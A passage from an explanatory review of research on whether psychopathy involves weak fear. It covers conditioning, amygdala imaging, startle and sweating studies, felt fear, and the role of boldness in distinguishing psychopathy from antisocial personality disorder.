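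Each man lay in the scanner and saw two abstract patterns, one at a time, for eight seconds each. One pattern always ended with a half-second shock to the ankle and the other never did. Before the experiment, each man chose a shock that he found painful but tolerable, so a difference in pain tolerance is unlikely to explain the results. He moved a cursor throughout to show how strongly he expected a shock, while electrodes on his foot recorded sweating.

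The men learned which pattern was dangerous and, on average, sweated more when they saw it. The psychopaths did not sweat significantly less than the other men. The response of their left amygdala differed more between the two patterns than the other men's did, and this group difference was large (d = 1.06).

Schultz and colleagues concluded that the low-fear model does not explain psychopathy. They also divided the psychopaths by their answers to an anxiety questionnaire. The ten calmer men, whom Lykken would have called primary psychopaths, sweated somewhat more in response to the dangerous pattern than the nine anxious ones. The calmer men also had more activity in an upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex that helps express fear, while the anxious men had more in a lower part that helps suppress it. Perhaps the weak fear in earlier studies came from secondary psychopaths trying to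 control their anxiety. In 1997, Arnett and two colleagues had similarly found that only anxious psychopaths sweated unusually little in response to threat.

This would be the opposite of what Lykken's theory predicts, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference in sweating between the two groups of psychopaths was not statistically significant (p = .068), and it rests on 19 men. In the strong amygdala result, the psychopaths may have looked unusually reactive because the comparison prisoners were unusually unreactive. The comparison prisoners' amygdalas did not respond significantly more to the dangerous pattern than to the safe one, although these men had clearly learned the difference and other parts of their brains responded to it.

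The study is still a serious problem for the claim that psychopaths can't learn to fear a signal, because a fundamental inability should have shown up in a simple task with a painful shock. Schultz and colleagues think the psychopaths did well because the patterns were in plain view and the men had little else to attend to.

### How far to trust the amygdala findings

Small samples could produce this kind of disagreement by chance. If Birbaumer's 20 participants formed two groups of ten, the true difference between the groups would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is a very large difference for psychology. A statistically significant result from such a small study is likely to exaggerate the true difference, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

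Pooling the studies has not strengthened the case for the theory. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined 25 fMRI studies of various tasks and linked psychopathy to *increased* activity in a region that included the amygdala. However, most of these tasks did not test fear, and the analysis included only studies that had searched the whole brain, leaving out those that had examined only the amygdala or another chosen region.

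A later review with some of the same authors avoided this restriction by counting all the relevant tests. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) report in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* that their 2022 review of the amygdala found no significant relationship with psychopathy in at least 76.5 percent of tests of amygdala activity and volume. The 2024 review covered the middle of the frontal lobes, and 85.4 percent of its 1,573 tests found no significant relationship. It lists five conditioning experiments, with between 15 and 50 participants each, none of which linked psychopathy to activity in the upper part of this area.

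Psychopathy may still be related to these brain regions even though most tests found nothing. If there were no relationship and researchers reported all their tests, only about 5 percent should be significant by chance, but nearly 15 percent were. In the upper part of the area, 77 percent of tests in the studies with the largest samples found nothing, compared with 94 percent in those with the smallest. Small samples are therefore probably hiding some real effects.

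But the significant results conflict. Of the tests relating total psychopathy scores to activity in that upper part, 16 found less activity, 21 found more and 176 found no difference. Such results give little support to a theory that predicts a weak response in a particular place, even if some of them are real.

Review articles have mostly left out the null results. According to Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, an excerpt from a book by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, about 70 percent of findings on the structure of the amygdala showed no link with psychopathy, but such findings made up less than 3 percent of those reported in reviews that focused on the amygdala. Larsen helped carry out several of these counts and is a committed critic of the idea that psychopathy is a brain disorder, but his choice of emphasis can't explain so large a gap. Despite this criticism, Eisenbarth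 and colleagues wrote in 2026 that brain imaging has "clearly documented" abnormalities in psychopathic adults, which is hard to reconcile with so many null results.

Scanning the amygdala may also be a poor way to measure fear. *Amygdala fMRI*, a general review of the method, raises serious questions about it, including whether the same person gives similar readings on different occasions. If readings vary widely from day to day, we can't learn much from them about a lasting trait.

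Amygdala activity is also not a simple measure of how frightened someone is. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* discusses a meta-analysis of 91 imaging studies in which the amygdala was not especially active during fear compared with other emotions. It also points out that many of the fear studies used pictures that were unpleasant but not obviously frightening, such as lava covering a road. Either way, the strong amygdala response in Schultz's prisoners and the weak one in Birbaumer's may not reflect how afraid they were.

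The measurements of sweating and startle are less direct evidence about the brain than the scans, but they deserve more weight because their results have been fairly similar across laboratories.

### Which trait goes with the weak reaction?

Prison studies usually group men by their total PCL-R scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a weak reaction to threat is linked to fearlessness, coldness or impulsiveness. López and colleagues tried to separate these traits with a conditioning experiment on 74 Spanish students who had completed the PPI.

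The students saw two neutral faces, each for eight seconds at a time. At first there were no shocks. Then, for 24 trials, only one of the faces ended with a half-second shock to the arm, and it did so every time. In the last set of trials, the shocks stopped. The students had chosen the strength of their own shocks beforehand, at a level they found very annoying but not painful. The researchers measured how much skin conductance rose in the first few seconds after each face appeared, before any shock.

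Students low in fearless dominance soon sweated more at the dangerous face than at the safe one. Those high in fearless dominance showed no significant difference between the faces. Yet the high scorers could say which face came with the shock, and they rated it as no less unpleasant than the low scorers did. They also reacted about as much to the shock itself, so their weak reaction was to the warning, as Lykken's hypothesis predicts.

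The other PPI scores did not predict conditioning. After López and colleagues controlled for sex, coldheartedness and impulsive antisocial traits, fearless dominance explained a further 9.4 percent of the variation in how well students had learned to fear the face. This corresponds to a correlation of about −.31. With only 72 usable recordings, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −.1 and −.5.

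The total PPI score was not significantly related to conditioning either. This result fits less well with Lykken's view that weak fear was the source of the whole disorder. In these students, weak fear was associated with poise and daring, but not with the selfishness, coldness or impulsiveness that he meant it to explain.

Other research outside prison mostly supports this. In 2011 Lilian Dindo and Don Fowles found that male students high in fearless dominance sweated less while they waited for a blast of noise. Those high in self-centered impulsivity did not sweat less during the wait, and they sweated more than others when they had to give a speech. Yancey and colleagues have found that a threat of shock impairs bold people's performance on mental tasks less than other people's. This finding is useful because it is based on performance rather than sweating.

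Studies of offenders are less clear. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013) gave 14 highly psychopathic violent offenders a conditioning task with faces and shocks, much like López's. They linked weak conditioning to the affective facet of the PCL-R, which covers callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. These traits seem closer to meanness than boldness. A sample of 14 is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that findings from confident students may not hold for violent criminals.

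Patrick, who helped devise the triarchic model, also worked on many of the studies that favor boldness, including López's experiment and the early startle research. The case for boldness would be stronger if more researchers with no stake in the model had tested it, though his involvement does not make the findings wrong.

### A countdown for children

Weak reactions to threat in adult prisoners could be a result of violence, drugs and years in prison, which might all make a person harder to alarm. To test whether low fear comes first, researchers have to measure it in children and follow them as they grow up.

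Bertoldi and colleagues used data from a long-running study of twins and triplets in the Los Angeles area. In the study, 1,082 children aged 9 or 10 watched numbers on a screen count down from 12 to 0, one per second. At zero they heard a very loud one-second blast of noise, at 105 decibels. This happened three times, and two more blasts came without a countdown. Parents rated the children's boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Five years later, parents in several hundred of the families rated these traits again, the teenagers also rated themselves, and 628 of the teenagers reported on their own antisocial behavior.

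Children whose parents considered them bolder sweated slightly less during the countdown (r = −.07). Meanness and disinhibition were not detectably related to sweating at that age. The pattern supports the triarchic model, but the effect is tiny. If the scores follow bell curves, the bolder of two randomly chosen children would sweat less only about 52 percent of the time.

The boldness scale had only ten items, and people's answers to them were not very consistent with one another. Such imprecise measurement weakens correlations, but adjusting for it would strengthen this one only to about −.09. The countdown measure may also have weakened the correlation, because it used only the first four seconds of each countdown and so is a poor measure of dread in the final moments before the noise.

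The later results were less tidy:

| Reaction at age 9–10 | Trait or behavior at age 14–15 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Sweating during the countdown | Meanness, rated by the teenager | −.08 |
| Sweating at the noise | Boldness, rated by parents | −.08 |
| Sweating at the first noise only | Boldness, rated by the teenager | −.10 |
| Sweating during the countdown | Nonaggressive antisocial behavior | −.08 |
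| Sweating at the noise | Nonaggressive antisocial behavior | −.09 |

The link between weak sweating and later meanness fits the triarchic model, which predicts that low fear can make some children mean as well as bold. But the link did not appear in the parents' ratings. Bertoldi and colleagues also tested many combinations of reactions, traits and ages, and the correlations were small, so a few of the significant ones may be due to chance.

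Weak sweating predicted rule-breaking such as delinquency, but not aggression. Parents' early ratings of boldness predicted aggression (r = .11). Bertoldi and colleagues suggest that weak sweating reflects a lack of anxiety about consequences, while parents notice social dominance, which can lead to fighting. Both were weaker predictors than early ratings of meanness and disinhibition, the traits that Miller and Lynam emphasize, which correlated between .21 and .25 with both kinds of antisocial behavior.

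Weak sweating in children may not reflect low fear. Isen and colleagues found that manipulative boys sweated less even when they heard ordinary tones and natural sounds, which were not unpleasant. These boys may have been less responsive to sounds in general.

### Conditioning at age three

Eisenbarth and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Glenn and others in which 28-year-olds with high scores on Hare's self-report scale had been less fearful and less restrained at age three. That fits Lykken's idea of a fearless temperament, although the lack of restraint could have mattered just as much.

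Yu Gao, Adrian Raine and colleagues tested conditioning itself in *Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime* (2010). They used skin conductance recordings from 1,795 three-year-olds in Mauritius, taken while the children heard one tone that came before an unpleasant noise and another that did not. Of these children, 137 had a criminal record by age 23. The team compared each of them with two others from the group who had no record but were of the same sex and ethnicity and had grown up in similar social circumstances.

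At three, the children who stayed out of trouble had sweated more at the tone that came before the noise, but the future offenders had not. Crime, drugs and prison can't explain a difference already present at that age, and the matching makes poverty an unlikely explanation too. This is stronger evidence that poor fear learning can come before misconduct than anything in Lykken's own work.

The link between poor fear conditioning at age three and later crime is not evidence about psychopathy in particular, because a criminal record does not show whether someone is charming or callous. Some of the future offenders may also have been inattentive rather than unafraid, since researchers could not ask three-year-olds whether they had noticed which tone came before the noise. Only about 8 percent of the group had a criminal record by 23, so most of the children who conditioned poorly probably never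 got one.

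## Does a weak reaction to threat mean less fear?

Sweating, heartbeats and blinks show how the body reacts to danger, but not how afraid a person feels. Lykken treated a weak bodily reaction as a sign of weak fear. In *Parsing fear*, Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil (2016) disputed that inference. They argued that researchers had used "fear" to mean several different things, and that psychopathic people may react weakly to threats and still feel about as much fear as anyone else.

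### Detecting, reacting and feeling

Suppose a hiker comes across a snake. Her brain picks out its shape among the leaves, her heart speeds up as she jumps back, and she feels frightened. Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues treat these as three separate processes. The first two, detecting a threat and reacting to it, are largely automatic. The third, feeling afraid, is conscious, and researchers can learn about it only by asking people. Ramos, Lomba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* that skin conductance, startle and conditioning all measure automatic processing. Conscious fear concerns how unpleasant a person finds the experience and whether they can identify the emotion.

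The three processes are only loosely connected. Hofmann and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who argued that detecting a threat is a crucial step toward conscious fear but contributes to it only indirectly. For example, someone who mistakes a garden hose for a snake might leap away before feeling anything.

In a meta-analysis, Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues found evidence that psychopathic people are worse at detecting threats and react less to them. The evidence that they feel less fear was much weaker. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the team also analyzed five other basic emotions and found signs that psychopathic people may experience happiness and anger abnormally, though the studies were too inconsistent for a firm conclusion. If the findings on happiness and anger hold up, fear may be one of the feelings psychopathy affects least, which is nearly the opposite of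 what Lykken thought.

Medical Xpress describes the work as the first empirical evidence that automatic and conscious processes can be separated. The method doesn't support so strong a claim, because very few studies had measured both in the same people. One set of studies could find a weak startle and another no clear difference in reported fear, even if people who startle weakly do feel less afraid.

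Much of Lykken's account of childhood could still be true even if psychopathic people feel fear normally. His account requires that the thought of a forbidden act makes most children uneasy but leaves a few untroubled. A boy whose brain does not register the act as dangerous will feel no unease about it, even if a large dog would terrify him. But saying he has a low "fear IQ" would then be misleading, because he would have an ordinary capacity for fear that too few things trigger.

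### How good is the evidence on felt fear?

Hofmann and colleagues found 17 studies that related psychopathic traits to people's own reports of fear or anxiety. Only three of them also recorded bodily reactions. The evidence on bodily reactions is much more extensive. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019), by Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, combined physiological data on 1,112 male offenders from 12 studies.

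In the first of the three studies, from 1994, Patrick and colleagues asked 54 male prisoners to imagine frightening scenes. The more antisocial prisoners, including the psychopathic ones, reported as much fear as the rest, but their bodies, especially their hearts, reacted less. Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues would expect this pattern. However, the men may have been rating how frightening a scene ought to be rather than how afraid they felt. Patrick's own explanation was that words and ideas are less effective at triggering bodily reactions in psychopathic people. If so, the results don't show how they react to real danger.

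In 2000 Pham and colleagues showed film clips to 14 psychopathic prisoners and 16 others, and the two groups reported similar feelings. But the clips meant to cause fear produced a mixture of moods. The groups were also so small that even identical average ratings would have been compatible with a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction.

The third study suggests less fear instead. In *Physiological reactivity in response to a fear-induced virtual reality experience*, Thomson, Aboutanos and colleagues (2019) had 103 students watch an interactive horror video through a headset. Students with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of Factor 1 showed little bodily change and felt happier afterward. They also reported being generally less afraid of social situations, aggression and injury. Hofmann and colleagues count all three studies as at least partial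 evidence that psychopathic people feel fear normally, which seems generous for this one.

When Marsh and colleagues asked 42 young people to recall emotional events from their own lives, the 18 with psychopathic traits also reported feeling fear less often and less strongly than the others (d of about 0.7). Their memories may have been inaccurate, but they were at least recalling real events.

Voulgaris, Biedermann and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of psychopathic traits on anxiety-related behaviors*, studied what people do as well as what they feel. They adapted a maze that researchers use to measure anxiety in mice and rats. Each of 160 healthy adults stood on a wooden cross 20 centimeters above the floor, wearing a virtual reality headset. The headset showed the cross on a cliff above the sea, with two arms supported by rock and two sticking out over a deep drop. Fans supplied the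 wind. The volunteers could explore for five minutes, then rated how anxious they had felt in each part of the maze.

People with higher psychopathy scores went out over the drop sooner and spent more time there (r = .30). They also said they had felt less anxious (r = −.23). When Voulgaris and colleagues considered all six scales of their psychopathy questionnaire together, only fearlessness predicted how anxious people said they felt, though lack of empathy predicted how often they went out over the drop.

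Fearlessness and felt anxiety are linked partly because the fearlessness scale includes the statement "There are few things that frighten me". The behavior is harder to dismiss, because people had to take the steps themselves. But everyone knew the real floor was just below them, and some of the bolder walkers may simply have found it easier to keep that in mind. The study recorded no bodily reactions, so it cannot show whether the calmer volunteers detected the drop as a threat.

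People can also distort a report of their feelings more easily than a blink. In the conditioning experiment by Veit and colleagues, the offenders whose skin reacted least to the face that signaled a shock rated that face more negatively than the others did. They may have disliked it without any bodily alarm, or, as Veit and colleagues suggest, some of the men may have been imitating a normal reaction. People who lie readily and want to make a good impression are unreliable reporters of their own fear, and a prisoner could have reasons to claim fear or to deny it.

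The evidence is too weak to show that psychopathic people feel a normal amount of fear. The studies that found no difference were small or used questionable methods to frighten people. Several of the studies that did find less fear tested students and other people outside prison, few of whom would count as psychopaths by Hare's standards.

### Attention and early detection

A weak reaction may also depend on what a person is attending to. *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* describes an experiment with 87 prisoners assessed with the PCL-R. The task directed the men's attention either to signs of a threat or to something else, and the signs appeared either early or late. As a group, psychopathic men had a weak startle only when the threat appeared after they had fixed their attention on another goal. When the threat came first, startle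 was weak only in psychopathic men with a good working memory, who could presumably keep their minds on the other task. A fixed inability to feel or react to fear should have weakened the startle in every condition. These men could apparently react with fear but did not when their attention was on something else, much as Newman had proposed for punishment.

Attention does not easily explain the weak sweating in Hare's countdown, however, since those prisoners had nothing else to do. If psychopathic people miss threats only because they are concentrating on something else, they should detect them normally at the earliest stage, before attention comes into play. Sylvers (2010), in *Childhood Psychopathic Features and Aggression*, tested this stage in 88 children aged 7 to 11 who were at risk of behavior problems. He used continuous flash suppression, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown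 to one eye temporarily keeps the child from noticing a face shown to the other, and measured how soon each child noticed the face. Most people notice a frightened face sooner than a neutral one, which suggests that the brain gives it priority before they are aware of it.

Children with more callous and unemotional traits were slower to detect frightened faces, as one would expect if poor threat detection begins early in life and does not depend on deliberate attention. They were also slower to detect disgusted faces, so the problem was not limited to fear. The result for frightened faces appeared in white children but not in Black children. Sylvers had only about 40 children in each of these groups, so this difference may be due to chance, but the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much. A frightened face is also only an indirect sign of danger.

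Results from adults are mixed. In *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* (2017), Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues concluded that frightened faces did not speed up attention in people with elevated psychopathic traits. But *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compared how quickly 21 psychopathic offenders and 43 others reacted to different faces, and found no sign of a specific problem with fear. The data were about five times as likely if the two groups did not differ in how they responded to the different faces as if they did.

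### Do psychopathic people enjoy fear?

In 2016 Hosker-Field and colleagues proposed that psychopathic people may register fear but find it less unpleasant than others do, or even like it. They showed frightening videos to 114 students. Those with higher psychopathy scores reported more positive feelings (r = .24) and fewer negative ones (r = −.27). *The joy of being frightened* (2023) found further support in an online sample of 353 adults, mainly for Factor 1 traits. The results for boldness were inconclusive.

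The proposal would explain why someone might seek out danger. A lack of fear alone does not explain this, because a person who feels nothing on a high ledge has no reason to climb up there. The proposal also changes the problem for parents, because a child who enjoys being frightened might be attracted by the risk of getting caught.

In 2025, Schneider and colleagues tested whether psychopathic people like frightening things. They used an approach-avoidance task, which is harder to fake than a rating. People see pictures and must quickly signal that they are moving toward or away from them. Most people take a little longer to move toward something unpleasant than away from it, because they must first suppress the urge to withdraw. If psychopathic people do like frightening things, they should be quicker than others to approach frightening pictures and slower to avoid them.

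Among 211 adults from the general population, those with more Factor 1 traits were quicker to approach the frightening pictures, as predicted (r = −.20 with reaction time). They were also predicted to be slower to avoid them, but they were slightly, though not significantly, faster. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to respond quickly may have hidden the expected slowness. That is possible, but the second prediction still failed. Boldness was unrelated to the difference between approach and avoidance times. This fits poorly with the triarchic model, in which boldness is supposed to be the trait most closely tied to low fear.

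The volunteers also rated the pictures from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). People with more Factor 1 traits gave the frightening pictures higher ratings (r = .37), but the average rating was only 1.78, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Someone two standard deviations above average on Factor 1 would therefore be expected to give a rating of about 2.2, which is less negative than average but still clearly negative.

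They also rated the *pleasant* pictures somewhat less positively, so both their positive and negative feelings may have been weaker. That would fit Cleckley's "poverty of the major emotions" better than it would fit a taste for fear. But it would not explain why they approached frightening pictures faster, although that effect was small.

A person who enjoys fear and a person who is unafraid but entertained are hard to tell apart, because both will report a good time at a horror film. Their bodily reactions should differ, because someone who enjoys being frightened must first be physically aroused. In Thomson and colleagues' study, the students with Factor 1 traits felt happier after the horror video, but their sweating and heart rhythm had hardly changed, which looks more like amusement than enjoyable fear. However, Maurer and colleagues cite a study by Thomson's group in which young people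 with psychopathic traits had larger bodily reactions to a frightening virtual scene and seemed to stay calm and alert while feeling afraid.

### Are psychopathic people thrill-seekers?

Researchers sometimes use a liking for dangerous activities as a measure of fearlessness. Maurer, Anderson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Examining the Association between Psychopathic Traits and Fearlessness* that this has given a false impression of psychopathic youths. Earlier studies found that such youths scored high on thrill-seeking, but those studies used questions rewritten for children, such as whether it is fun to ride a bicycle down a big hill. A boy may agree because he likes immediate fun or because his parents have forbidden it, rather than because he is fearless.

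Maurer and colleagues therefore gave the original adult questionnaire, which asks about things like flying an airplane, to 220 boys and young men in a maximum-security institution in New Mexico. They measured psychopathic traits with five different instruments and found that these traits were associated with *lower* interest in such adventures and higher scores for disinhibited pleasure-seeking. They conclude that these young people are impulsive but not fearless.

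The study is good evidence that psychopathic offenders are not usually drawn to adventure. It is weaker evidence that they feel normal fear, because people can be uninterested in parachuting without being afraid of it, and few boys in a New Mexico prison probably had much chance to develop an interest. Studies that favor Lykken have the same problem. Voulgaris and colleagues found that sensation-seeking rose with psychopathy scores (r = .33), but their psychopathy questionnaire is derived from the PPI, which counts a taste for risk as part of psychopathy. Earlier work by Maurer's group with adult prisoners likewise found that thrill-seeking was related to scores on a short form of the PPI but not to scores on the PCL-R.

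### Trait anxiety

Trait anxiety, or how anxious a person generally feels, differs from how they react to a threat. Voulgaris and colleagues summarize a 2015 meta-analysis by Karen Derefinko, in which anxiety and fear had almost no relation to total psychopathy scores. Factor 1 was associated with less of both, while Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial side, was associated with more anxiety. Opposite associations like these can nearly cancel out in the total score. In a study of 156 prisoners by Hale and colleagues, anxiety correlated −.17 with Factor 1 and .25 with Factor 2. If the two factors correlate about .5 with each other and count equally, anxiety would correlate only about .05 with their sum.

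These results modestly support Cleckley's observation that his patients were seldom nervous, and they fit Karpman's distinction between calm and anxious psychopaths somewhat better. But a correlation of −.17 means Factor 1 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in anxiety, so many people with strong Factor 1 traits must worry as much as anyone else.

The correlation between psychopathy and anxiety can even change sign depending on the anxiety questionnaire. Hofmann and colleagues describe two studies that measured psychopathy with versions of the same scale. Burns and colleagues used a standard test of general anxiety, which correlated .17 with primary psychopathy and .69 with secondary psychopathy. Hughes and colleagues used questions about the behavioral inhibition system, and the correlations were −.43 and −.28. The general anxiety test may partly reflect distress that impulsive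 people bring on themselves, whereas the behavioral inhibition questions are about worry over punishment and mistakes.

### What a decisive test would measure

*An analysis of conscious fear and automatic threat response in psychopathy*, a thesis from the University of Alabama, comes close to the right design by measuring sweating, heart rate and reported feelings in the same 64 men and women in a county jail. Total psychopathy scores were related to almost none of these measures. This fits neither Lykken's hypothesis nor the view of Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues, who would expect at least the bodily reactions to be weak. However, with 64 people, the study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a correlation of .23, the size of the link with felt anxiety in the virtual maze. The two factors could also have had opposite effects that cancelled out in the total scores.

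A better test would expose people to a real but safe threat, such as a shock they had agreed to, and measure how quickly they detected the warning, how much they sweated and startled, and how afraid they felt at that moment. They would also report whether the feeling was pleasant. In some trials they would watch for the warning, and in others they would be busy with another task. The main explanations predict different results for people high in psychopathy:

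| Explanation | Bodily reaction | Reported feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Weak fear (Lykken) | Weak, even when they watch for the threat | Little fear |
| Weak automatic response (Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues) | Weak | Ordinary fear |
| Narrow attention | Weak only when they are busy with something else | Ordinary fear when they notice the threat |
| Enjoyment of fear | Ordinary arousal | Excitement or pleasure |

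The researchers would need separate scores for boldness, meanness and disinhibition, because different explanations may be right for different traits. They would also need a measure of trait anxiety to distinguish calm psychopaths from anxious ones. A sample of about 194 people would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .2, but they would need more people to compare the traits with one another. Some participants should be prisoners with high PCL-R scores, since Lykken's theory is about people like them.

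## Does boldness help to identify psychopathy or predict harm?

Even if bold people react less to threat, boldness need not be part of psychopathy. Miller and Lynam's correlations suggest that fearless dominance by itself has little to do with crime, and their opponents largely accept this. Researchers have therefore looked at whether boldness matters less directly, for example by distinguishing psychopaths from ordinary offenders or by making callous and impulsive people more dangerous.

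### Telling psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder

The second edition of the DSM said that "a mere history of repeated legal or social offenses" did not justify a diagnosis of antisocial personality. Clinicians at the time compared their impressions of a patient with a paragraph about a typical case, and their diagnoses were notoriously unreliable. *Psychopathy and the DSM* (Crego and Widiger, 2014) describes a major shift in 1980, when the third edition introduced specific criteria, mostly about conduct. These made it easier for two clinicians to agree, but they left out much of Cleckley's description of a calm and charming patient.

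Patrick and his collaborators think boldness is a large part of the concept of psychopathy that the diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder lost. To test this, researchers predict PCL-R scores from meanness and disinhibition, then measure how much adding boldness improves the prediction. They do the same for symptoms of antisocial personality disorder. If boldness helps to separate the two conditions, it should improve the prediction of PCL-R scores more than the prediction of those symptoms.

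Venables, Hall and Patrick (2013), in *Differentiating psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder*, studied two groups of male offenders, one of 157 men and the other of 169. In both groups, boldness improved the prediction of PCL-R scores, especially on the interpersonal facet, which covers charm, grandiosity and manipulation, but not the prediction of antisocial personality disorder.

In *Boldness explains a key difference between psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder*, Wall, Wygant and Sellbom (2015) counted symptoms of antisocial personality disorder in 152 male prisoners and tested whether the triarchic traits helped to predict psychopathy beyond that count. Boldness improved the prediction of Factor 1 and of the interpersonal facet.

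In a much larger study, *Are Fearless Dominance Traits Superfluous in Operationalizing Psychopathy?*, Murphy, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2016) analyzed data from 1,565 offenders who had taken the PPI. Fearless dominance accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in PCL-R totals beyond what the other PPI scores explained. It added 7 percent for the interpersonal facet, while self-centered impulsivity added 2 percent and coldheartedness almost nothing. Fearless dominance did not noticeably improve the prediction of antisocial personality disorder.

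Six percent corresponds to a correlation of about .25, so this result does not really conflict with the weak correlations in Miller and Lynam's meta-analysis. Murphy and colleagues call the contribution modest but meaningful, whereas the critics take correlations of about this size as evidence that boldness is peripheral.

The results for women were weaker. Among the roughly 260 women, who made up about one in six of the offenders, fearless dominance improved prediction of only the interpersonal facet, by 3 percent. Murphy and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that a dominant manner may do less to help a woman get what she wants, or that the PPI may measure boldness less well in women. Because the sample of women was small, the difference needs to be replicated. If it is, it will be harder to argue that boldness is essential to psychopathy in general.

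In men, boldness helps to distinguish a high PCL-R score from a mere history of antisocial conduct. The offenders reported their own boldness on a questionnaire, while trained raters scored the PCL-R from interviews and files, so a shared measurement method cannot explain the link.

But boldness is most strongly linked to the interpersonal facet, and one would expect that link even if boldness were irrelevant to the disorder. A relaxed, confident talker is likely to strike an interviewer as charming and perhaps grandiose, and so to score higher on that facet. A large vocabulary might have the same effect, though nobody would conclude that it is part of psychopathy. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can show how far existing measures already include boldness, but not whether they *should* include it.

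The psychopathy specifier in the *DSM-5* mentions "a bold interpersonal style that may mask maladaptive behaviors", which reflects the view that boldness matters. *Examining the associations between DSM-5 section III antisocial personality disorder traits* (Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the manual's newer, trait-based diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder with several psychopathy measures in community and university samples. The diagnostic traits correlated fairly strongly with the psychopathy measures, except those of boldness. The specifier's traits accounted for much of the variation in boldness, but this was almost inevitable because two of the three are low anxiety and low social withdrawal. The study therefore shows that the specifier adds boldness to the diagnosis, but it does not show that the diagnosis needs boldness.

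### Psychopathy measures other than the PCL-R

In 2016 Lilienfeld and colleagues published a meta-analysis that left out the PCL-R, which may underrepresent boldness, and the questionnaires based on it. Across 32 samples totaling 10,693 people, boldness correlated .39 with other measures of psychopathy, and .44 with the better-validated ones. Miller and Lynam's figure was only .16. Lilienfeld and Watts conclude that earlier meta-analyses may have underestimated how relevant boldness is.

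The higher correlation may simply reflect which questions these measures include. Suppose a psychopathy questionnaire has three sections, on boldness, meanness and disinhibition, that contribute equally to the total and are uncorrelated with one another. The boldness section will then correlate 1/√3, or about .58, with the total, because it makes up a third of it. The correlation will be somewhat lower if boldness is measured with a separate questionnaire. If the two boldness scores correlate .77, as boldness and fearless dominance did in Patrick's prison sample, it will be about .58 × .77, or .44. A correlation as high as the one in the meta-analysis can therefore arise even if boldness is unrelated to the other parts of psychopathy.

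Psychopathy measures differ in how much boldness they contain, and this affected Murphy and colleagues' results. On Levenson's self-report scale, which has few questions about poise or daring, fearless dominance did not help to predict primary psychopathy and was associated with slightly lower secondary psychopathy scores. Fearless dominance did predict scores on the antisocial scale of a general questionnaire, particularly on a subscale about thrill-seeking and fearless risk-taking. Murphy and colleagues concede that overlapping questions may partly explain this link.

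A fairer test is to remove the boldness questions from a psychopathy measure and see whether boldness still correlates with the rest. The PPI allows a rough version of this test because its other scores contain little boldness. Among Murphy's offenders, fearless dominance correlated −.06 with self-centered impulsivity and .14 with coldheartedness. Lilienfeld and Watts also cite a 2012 study by Visser and colleagues suggesting that low anxiety, as the PPI measures it, may be largely unrelated to the other main features of psychopathy.

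The many test developers who included boldness did not decide to do so independently. As Berg, Lilienfeld and Sellbom (2017) note in *The Role of Boldness in Psychopathy*, all the major measures since 1941 draw at least partly on Cleckley. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that boldness is part of what many psychologists mean by psychopathy, but much weaker evidence that bold people tend to have the other psychopathic traits.

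### Does boldness make other traits more harmful?

To test whether boldness interacts with the other triarchic traits, researchers use a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several scores at once. With boldness (B) and disinhibition (D), both measured in standard deviations from the average, the equation is:

Harm = a + b·B + c·D + d·(B × D) + e·B²

The number a is the predicted harm for someone average in both traits, and b and c are the separate effects of boldness and disinhibition. The product B × D is the interaction term. If d is positive, the effect of boldness on predicted harm increases with disinhibition. If e is positive, it increases with boldness itself.

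In this example, which uses invented numbers, harm is a score on a misconduct scale, with a = 10, b = 1 and c = 4. In the additive case, d = 0 and e = 0; in the interactive case, d = 1 and e = 0; and in the curvilinear case, d = 0 and e = 1. The table gives the predicted harm for a careful person (D = −1) and an impulsive person (D = 1) at three levels of boldness.

| Pattern | Careful, B = 0 | Careful, B = 1 | Careful, B = 2 | Impulsive, B = 0 | Impulsive, B = 1 | Impulsive, B = 2 |
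|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Interactive | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Curvilinear | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |

In the additive case, each step in boldness adds one point for everyone. In the interactive case, each step adds nothing for careful people and two points for impulsive ones, which is roughly what the triarchic model suggests. In the curvilinear case, the second step does more harm than the first, whether or not the person is impulsive. Daniel Blonigen proposed a pattern of this kind in 2013, in which moderate boldness might be harmless or even protective, while extreme boldness leads to trouble.

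Both ideas could explain the weak correlations between boldness and crime. If boldness made careful people less harmful and impulsive people more harmful by the same amount, its overall correlation with harm could be zero.

Two studies from 2016 tested for interactions and curved relationships and found little evidence of either. Vize, Lynam and colleagues measured fearless dominance in early adolescence and antisocial behavior in adulthood. They found neither pattern and concluded that researchers should stop treating boldness as an essential part of psychopathy. Gatner, Douglas and Hart found no interaction between boldness and disinhibition in students, and only a slight curve for physical aggression, which they thought too small to matter. In their study, boldness had an additive effect, improving the prediction of risky behavior and nonphysical victimization beyond what meanness and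 disinhibition explained.

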